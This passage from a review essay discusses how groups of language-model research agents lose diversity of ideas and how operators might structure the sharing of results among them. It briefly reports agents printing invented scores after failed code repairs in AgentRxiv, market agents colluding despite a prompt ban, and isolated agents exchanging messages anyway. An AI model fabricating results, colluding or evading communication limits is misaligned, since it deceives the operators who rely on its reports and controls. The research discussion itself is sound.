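In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of three to seven agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together. They collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics and measured variety with the Vendi score, which gives an effective number of distinct ideas. Ten proposals would score 1 if they were identical and 10 if they had nothing in common. When human experts judged which of two sets was more varied, the set they chose had the higher score 87 percent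 of the time.

Larger groups produced few additional distinct ideas. The score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, which works out to about 3.1 distinct ideas per group of three and 3.3 per group of seven.

The roles assigned in the prompts mattered more. Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.1, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.7. The experts' proposals were marked somewhat higher for quality, 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9, though a language model did the marking. When all members had equal standing, senior roles produced more variety than junior ones. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of variety to expertise combined with hierarchy or fixed roles, not to expertise alone.

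They also compared three ways of organising the discussion. Groups whose members first wrote down ideas alone started with the most variety. Groups that split into subgroups recovered some variety midway and criticised one another's ideas more in the later rounds. Groups that used ordinary open discussion started with much less variety than those that wrote alone first, and tended to agree too early. They conclude that dense communication speeds up convergence. The comparison fits that conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of communication density, because the three procedures also differ in timing and grouping.

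The benefit also varied with the model. Subgroups appeared to reduce variety in groups of o1-mini, a reasoning model, though that comparison did not fully control for the agents' roles. GPT-5.1 produced a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement the researchers tried, so the lack of variety seems to come mostly from the model.

An operator who watches a single discussion could miss the problem. Within a session, the ideas spread out somewhat from round to round while the group's general direction settled. The loss showed up when the researchers compared proposals from many separate sessions on the same topic.

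Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied much longer conversations, in which three copies of a model talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no task and no outside information. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from its starting point. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely in meaning.

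The researchers tried 13 kinds of remedy, including different prompts, a mix of models, groups of up to ten, and random disturbances every 30 rounds, but none reliably broadened the conversation. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, which makes word choice more random, increased the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36-fold, but its semantic distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to produce varied text made separate conversations differ more, but mainly because each one became incoherent in a different way.

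Most of these tests used only three conversations per model and condition, so they could have missed a remedy with a modest benefit. A single model talking to itself showed the same early movement followed by a slowdown. This kind of collapse therefore does not require links between agents, and removing those links would probably not fix it.

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a topic, a deadline and a product, whereas Kong and colleagues deliberately gave theirs nothing to work on. This may be why Chen and colleagues found arrangements that helped, in apparent disagreement with Kong and colleagues about remedies. Neither study returned experimental results to the agents. A group that regularly runs experiments gets new information from outside, which might keep its ideas more varied. The longer its agents talk between experiments, the closer they come to the conditions in which Kong and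 colleagues saw ideas stop developing.

Variety among proposals is also different from the diversity Zollman's groups need. His groups have to keep testing a method after bad results. A team could write ten very different proposals and still drop nine of them after one unlucky run each.

### Small models, short tasks and few agents

Many of these experiments used small or older models because group experiments need so many calls. Shi and colleagues' main results come from a model with seven billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b uses only about five billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time. Some of the faults may be temporary, since GPT-6 Luna shared far more of its failures than the Qwen models did in Zheng and colleagues' study. But it herded more when it reasoned more, so better models may not fix herding.

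More capable agents may also gain less from working together. *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, compared single agents with teams under equal reasoning budgets and found that the benefit of coordination shrank as the single agents improved.

The tasks were also short. Games in the study by He and colleagues lasted 15 rounds, and teams in the study by Shi and colleagues had ten rounds, while Zollman's six-agent groups took between 200 and 1,400 rounds on average to reach the truth. A short task favours networks that spread results quickly and leaves little time for a neglected option to recover. The largest group had 40 agents, too few to show what happens among thousands.

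None of these experiments gave agents Zollman's problem, in which they choose between two nearly equal methods with noisy results and get no new evidence about a method once nobody uses it. A direct test would give that problem to groups of language models, some connected in a cycle and others in a complete network. It would need about 200 groups per network to detect a difference between success rates of 80 and 90 percent with reasonable confidence, and nearly 700 to detect one between 85 and 90 percent. With 200 groups of six agents and as many rounds as Zollman's simulations took, the test would require between 240,000 and 1.7 million calls per network. The lower figure is only about twice the roughly 115,000 calls that He et al. made for each version of their prompt. The experimenters would also have to disguise the problem, since a model that recognises a textbook bandit problem might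 explore more carefully than it does when comparing two training recipes at work.

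## How results could flow among research agents, and first reports from running populations

Nobody has yet tested groups of language models on Zollman's problem, so anyone connecting research agents must choose a design without direct evidence. The operator of such a group has more options than a human community does, because it controls far more than any journal or funding agency.

### What an operator can set

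Human scientists choose their own topics, talk to whom they like and cannot choose to forget a paper they have read. But an operator of AI research agents can decide which agents read which results and when, assign experiments, and restart an agent from a copy saved before it read a misleading result. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats communication as a policy that can choose which agents can communicate at each step, so the same agents could work in isolated pairs for a week and then form a complete network for a day.

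These powers remove several obstacles in human science. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) cites a 2023 overview in which Wu and O'Connor compared ways of promoting transient diversity and asked whether each would be practical and ethical. They favoured coordination by funding bodies, which can put most of their money into the leading theory, keep smaller sums for its rivals, and hold lotteries where reviewers disagree. They also favoured supporting researchers whom their fields have overlooked and requiring companies to share results. They advised against limiting communication because scientists want to publish and have many ways to, academic science has a norm of openness, and the delay brings little benefit if the problem is easy.

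| Obstacle in human science | Does it apply to research agents? |
|---|---|
| Scientists will share results whatever the rules | Much less, if the operator really controls the channels |
| Nobody can tell scientists what to study | No |
| Equipment and training tie a lab to its topic | Not for work done on computers |
| Working on an unlikely theory can cost a scientist credit | No |
| Nobody sees all the results | No, if one archive holds them |
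| Experts disagree about which theories are promising | Yes |
| Nobody knows in advance how hard the problem is | Yes |
| Some experiments harm people | Yes |

Most of the obstacles that disappear had limited what funders could do, so the option Wu and O'Connor already preferred becomes even easier. Cutting links also becomes practical, but their objection about wasted time remains. That objection rests on simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues. O'Connor worked on both papers, so their conclusions against cutting links are not independent.

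### Six ways to share

| Design | How it could save a good method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything at once | A large sample outweighs a few unlucky results | A misleading batch reaches everyone |
| Separate groups that exchange results at intervals | Bad luck stays in one group until the exchange | Groups repeat one another's work |
| Release results after a delay | Agents finish more tests before anyone reacts | Good news and corrections arrive late |
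| Share data and failures, but no rankings or verdicts | Agents have no obvious leader to copy | Every agent has to analyse the data itself |
| Share everything, but assign some agents to unpopular methods | Evidence about every method keeps arriving | Some runs go to methods that are probably worse |
| Vary the models and their starting beliefs | Someone is confident enough to go on testing | Some of the models will be weaker |

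Delaying the release of shared results only partly protects a better method from being abandoned early, because each agent still sees its own results. Suppose 100 agents each run ten trials a day of a new method that succeeds 51 percent of the time, while the old one succeeds half the time. If they pool their results every evening, there is a 26 percent chance that the first day's total will make the new method look worse. After ten days the chance is only 2.3 percent, so the operator might hold all results back until then. But on the first day about 35 percent of the agents would see more failures than successes in their own ten trials, and they might abandon the new method.

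The delay therefore works only if the agents commit to finishing their tests. Once committed, they can safely read everyone's results on the first evening, because they will carry on regardless. In a bandit problem, commitment rather than secrecy protects the better method. Secrecy is more useful when agents are searching for new ideas, since an agent that has read the leader's code may drift towards it while supposedly working on its own approach.

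Withholding rankings would also do little in the bandit model. Zollman's agents share only counts of successes, and they still lock in because anyone with the counts can work out which method is ahead. Withholding rankings might help where copying is the danger, as it was for the data scientists who all saw the same four leading models. That evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not test sharing data without a leaderboard.

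Sharing failures saves work, but the benefit depends heavily on how agents record them. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a group that usually has three agents analysing results and six running experiments. Every agent can read every result. The agents form teams around different research directions, and each team keeps a registry of dead ends. Scores vary from run to run, so agents repeat the run when an apparent improvement is within the normal variation, before it can become the new champion.

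That rule guards against false successes but not against false failures. Suppose a change improves the true score by half the standard deviation between runs, and the agents know the champion's true score. The change will look worse in a single run 31 percent of the time, and in two runs in a row about 10 percent of the time. If the registry records a change as a dead end after one slightly worse run, that result won't be checked the way an apparent success would be. Recording the number of runs and their scores would let a later agent judge whether to try again.

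On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, Gao and colleagues' system placed at the 74th percentile on public leaderboards on average, compared with the 66th for a single agent with the same experimental budget. The result supports using teams that share failures, but a comparison with one agent can't show which team members should communicate with each other.

As a population grows, it can test unpopular methods with a smaller share of its trials. A population that runs 100,000 trials a day could reserve 1 percent of them, or 1,000 trials, for a method it has otherwise dropped. If the method is one percentage point worse than the usual one, the population loses about ten successes a day out of 50,000. If it is one point better, ten days of reserved trials will show this with a probability of about 98 percent. Ten agents running ten trials each per day could reserve only one trial a day at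 the same rate, so they would need 27 years. To detect a difference of a tenth of a point, even the large population would need almost three years, though choosing the worse method would also lose fewer successes.

An operator could also give one agent a strong starting belief. By the earlier bound for complete networks, starting one agent at 0.99 limits the chance of ever dropping the better method to about 1 percent. If the new method succeeds only 49 percent of the time, that agent gives up on it after seeing 115 more failures than successes, which takes about 5,700 trials on average.

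This arithmetic applies only to an agent that starts out confident and then follows Bayes's rule. A language model prompted to champion a method might keep championing it regardless of the evidence, or stop after one bad result. Using different models is a more natural way to create disagreement, but their errors are often correlated too.

### Restrict the links or change the agents

Software can enforce a restriction on links between agents, whereas a language model may not follow an instruction to keep an open mind. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study of simulated markets in which language-model agents could collude. Enforced rules reduced severe collusion from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent, while a ban written in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. Collusion is a different problem from early agreement, but the result suggests that relying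 on prompts to keep agents diverse is risky.

Restricting links can also protect ideas that nobody has had yet. An operator can't reserve test runs for a method that doesn't exist, but it can let twenty agents develop their own ideas before any of them reads the first good one. Separation helps by giving the population more starting points, not by making any single agent more inventive. In the formula-finding experiment by Shi and colleagues, each of the five independent agents repeated itself about as much as the single agent with the whole budget, but the five repeated different things from one another.

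Separate groups can also check one another. Wu and O'Connor accept temporary isolation for this purpose. Their example is the Event Horizon Telescope, where four teams each made an image of a black hole by a different method before comparing them. The agreement between the images meant more because no team had seen another's. This reason for isolation applies to people checking the same claim, and is different from wanting to preserve rival theories.

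The case for changing the agents instead is that an operator can separate what they test from what they believe. All the agents can read all the evidence and agree that a method is probably worse, while some keep testing it because the schedule requires it. Anyone who needs a decision today gets the best estimate the whole group's data can support. In a sparse network, each agent has only part of the evidence, and many may use the worse method for a long time.

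How much a group's organisation matters also depends on its agents. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 generate research ideas in two discussion formats. When the agents played senior researchers with firm views, changing the format shifted the variety of ideas by 2.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. The effect was significantly smaller when they played less directive, more exploratory researchers. Operators whose agents defer less to one another may therefore need to restrict communication less.

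Some changes to agents work only by making them ignore evidence. Gabriel and O'Connor added confirmation bias to Zollman's second model. When results arrive from a neighbour, an agent works out how probable they were given its present beliefs. If that probability is λ, it accepts the results with probability

λ^*t*,

where *t* measures how intolerant the agent is. If *t* is 0, it accepts everything. Results that the agent thought had a 5 percent chance get through 22 percent of the time if *t* is 0.5, 5 percent of the time if *t* is 1, and 0.25 percent of the time if *t* is 2. Agents always accept their own results.

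Moderately biased groups agreed on the better method more often than unbiased ones in every type of network the researchers tried. An agent that ignores some unwelcome results keeps testing longer, much as it would with fewer neighbours. The biased groups also took longer to agree, sometimes much longer, and gained little when the problem was easy.

In another version, agents rejected any result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold. Some groups split permanently, because members on the wrong side no longer accepted the evidence that could have changed their minds. With a high threshold, fewer agents ended up with correct beliefs. Moderately biased agents, by contrast, always have some chance of accepting a surprising result, so they can eventually agree.

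Gabriel and O'Connor don't recommend bias where a funding body can coordinate research, but they think it may be more useful in groups that nobody coordinates. An operator of research agents can schedule the extra testing that bias would produce, without spending money on results that its agents then ignore. The operator should still check how its models respond to surprising results, because a model that rejects them outright could leave a group divided even when every agent sees every result.

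### A preprint server for agents

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built an early version of a shared archive, a server where teams of agents, called laboratories, could search papers that agents had already written. Each laboratory read the literature, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The laboratories looked for prompting methods that would help GPT-4o mini, a small language model, solve more of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test.

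| Arrangement | Papers written | Best accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without a new method | None | 70.2% | |
| One laboratory that could not read earlier agent papers | 40 | 73.4–73.8% | |
| One laboratory that read its own earlier papers | 40 | 78.2% | $92 |
| Three laboratories sharing a server | 120 | 79.8% | $280 |

The largest gain came from letting a laboratory read its own earlier work, which is evidence for the value of memory rather than of links between laboratories. The difference between linked and single laboratories was smaller. The three laboratories that shared a server averaged 78.7 percent, while three more that Schmidgall and Moor ran singly averaged 77.4 percent, a difference of six or seven problems out of 500.

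The best score of 79.8 percent also benefited from more attempts. With 500 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 1.9 percentage points. If all the methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 120 would still beat the best of 40 by about 0.75 points through luck alone. (Every method faced the same problems, so the errors were partly shared and the true figure is probably lower.)

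Sharing did save time. The three laboratories reached 76.2 percent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. The seven papers appear to be per laboratory, which would make the total work almost the same, 21 papers against 23. By the end, the three laboratories had spent three times as much money for a gain of 1.6 points, and some of their experiments had overlapped.

Some of the papers also contained invented results. When code failed, a repair step sometimes deleted the core of the method or added lines that printed realistic but false scores. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. But other laboratories could read a paper as soon as an agent submitted it, so an archive like this can spread a false result before anyone checks it.

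Everything on the server was open, but it was also not a complete network, because each laboratory read only five agent papers before writing its own. The search engine ranked papers by similarity to the query. In a population of a million, no agent could read everything the others wrote, so the search ranking would largely determine who learned from whom. A ranking that showed everyone the same five papers would recreate Bala and Goyal's royal family.

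### Full sharing with rules for variety

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for sharing everything. In it, teams of identical agents share a folder of messages, failures, scores and files. Three rules preserve some variety. Each agent must claim an approach no other agent has claimed, it may adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it must then keep at least one meaningful variation of its own.

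The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out a game's rules by playing it. Newer models do much better on these games. Teams of three completed 4.6 percent of games. When three agents worked separately, at least one of them completed a game 1.4 percent of the time. For five agents, the figures were 8.0 percent as a team and 2.2 percent separately. Matching the team of three would have taken 13 separate agents, and matching the team of five would have taken 33. Those separate agents would have produced about four to five times as much text as the teams did.

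All of the five-agent teams' successes came from four games. They completed one of these in 65 percent of attempts, although none of 64 agents working alone had completed it. Communication also used up some of the budget before it began to help. On two games where sharing normally helped, five agents that split the usual budget equally did worse than one agent with all of it. Sharing also brought no advantage over separate attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks where agents often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better.

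In a longer test, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy. They started with four different approaches. When one agent found a good design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes and then improved different parts of it. The team's final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best program from four agents working separately and 2,461 bytes for the best known human solution.

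The last improvements came from a branch that had fallen behind. When the team's best version was 1,970 bytes, one agent combined its own 1,993-byte version with part of a colleague's and reached 1,959. The colleague then removed two more bytes. A group that dropped every version longer than its best would have missed these improvements. In another test, an agent read a colleague's description of a slow method for packing shapes and rebuilt the method without reading the code. After further work on its speed, the new version produced the team's biggest advance, so sharing an idea can sometimes be more useful than sharing a finished program.

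In both the games and the optimisation tasks, agents could clearly see when they had made progress, so bad luck was unlikely to make them abandon a good approach. These tests are therefore closer to landscape models than to Zollman's. They also compare full sharing under the three rules with no communication, so they don't show how much the rules contributed or whether a sparse network would have done even better.

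### Islands of programs

Designers of evolutionary program search have long divided populations of programs into separate groups, or "islands", that exchange results at intervals. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a well-known program search system. In its basic cycle, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model changes some of the better programs in a population and a separate program scores the new versions. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's developers mention islands as an inspiration but give few details, and that OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, normally keeps each new program on its parent's island. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), islands periodically exchange their best programs along fixed links. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent runs each island, periodically sees the best programs from neighbouring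 islands, and decides whether to use them. The popularity of islands shows that the design is practical, but it doesn't show how much the separation improves results.

### Ten thousand agents with conferences

Asaria and colleagues apply the same idea to a much larger population. They cite Zollman's work as a reason to treat communication as a design decision. About ten thousand agents have done research in their system, Research City. Only a few hundred of these are principal investigators, who choose what to propose, and the rest work in groups under them.

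A human "mayor" announces a research aim and a budget of computing time. Each principal investigator can submit a proposal or explain why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges score the proposals, and the best ones get funding. The principal investigators present their results at periodic conferences. The gaps between conferences are meant to allow time to test different approaches before everyone sees which one is ahead. Some agents act as sceptics and compete for funds to repeat or refute other agents' work. They never exchange messages with the agents they check.

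The first aim was to improve pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. The laboratories soon converged on "growth", building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One of the first papers reported a small gain but left open whether to count the computing used to train the small model. A laboratory that had not taken part in this work then rebuilt the experiment and included that computing. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing.

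Chance probably doesn't explain that gain. The laboratory trained three models with each method, and the gap between the methods was almost a hundred times larger than the differences among the three models that started from scratch. But other laboratories tested the same claim without exchanging messages, and they did not all agree. The mayor has announced another round of funding to settle the question. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers yet.

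The disagreement is a point in favour of separation. If every laboratory had used the same training code and accounting, they might all have reported the same figure, and any error in it would have been harder to notice.

It is less clear whether the conferences kept different approaches alive. The population settled on growth during its first research aim, and nobody knows what the neglected alternatives would have achieved. The mayor also based later calls for proposals on the laboratories' papers, so early findings could influence the whole population even if the laboratories never communicated with one another. The same three judges scored every proposal, so they also influenced the whole population. The judge meant to reward bold ideas gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two. Asaria and colleagues say that either bold proposals were scarce or this judge was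 too harsh.

Research City's designers have not yet compared it with an unorganised group of agents or a centrally planned one given the same computing budget. Without that comparison, its results can't show whether conferences, sceptics and competitive funding work better than letting everyone read everything. The designers also list the best frequency of communication as an open problem. An operator could help to solve it by running two copies of the city on the same problem and holding conferences more often in one.

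### What restricted communication costs

Groups that can't see one another's work will repeat it, and similar agents will repeat it more. In a study that Asaria and colleagues cite, language models produced 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 5 percent, or 200, were distinct. Suppose ten isolated groups each test 100 of these 200, chosen at random. Together they will cover almost all of them, but they will run 1,000 tests, while groups that shared everything could test each idea once with 200. If one test is enough to judge an idea, 800 tests are wasted, but if results are noisy, the repetition is more useful because each idea gets about five tests from different groups.

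Corrections also travel more slowly. If one agent in a ring of a million finds a bug in the evaluation code, the news takes half a million rounds to reach the agent on the far side. If every agent instead had five randomly chosen contacts, the network would still be sparse, but news would typically cross it in about ten rounds. Misleading results would spread just as fast. An operator can avoid this trade-off by sending bug reports and retractions to everyone at once while holding back early results.

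Splitting agents into separate groups also makes human oversight harder. When all agents use one archive, a person can search it to find out why they dropped a method. With a hundred groups, that person may have to compare a hundred records and work out which results each group had seen. An operator can keep a complete record for its staff, since restrictions on agents need not apply to people, but the staff would still have to interpret it.

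Isolation can also fail. In a 2026 incident that Asaria and colleagues describe, agents meant to work in isolation exchanged messages anyway. In a smaller failure, a Research City agent mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. Such leaks matter for science as well as security, because agreement between two groups is independent confirmation only if neither has seen the other's work. An operator that relies on separate groups therefore needs a record of what each agent read, as well as the links it was supposed to have.
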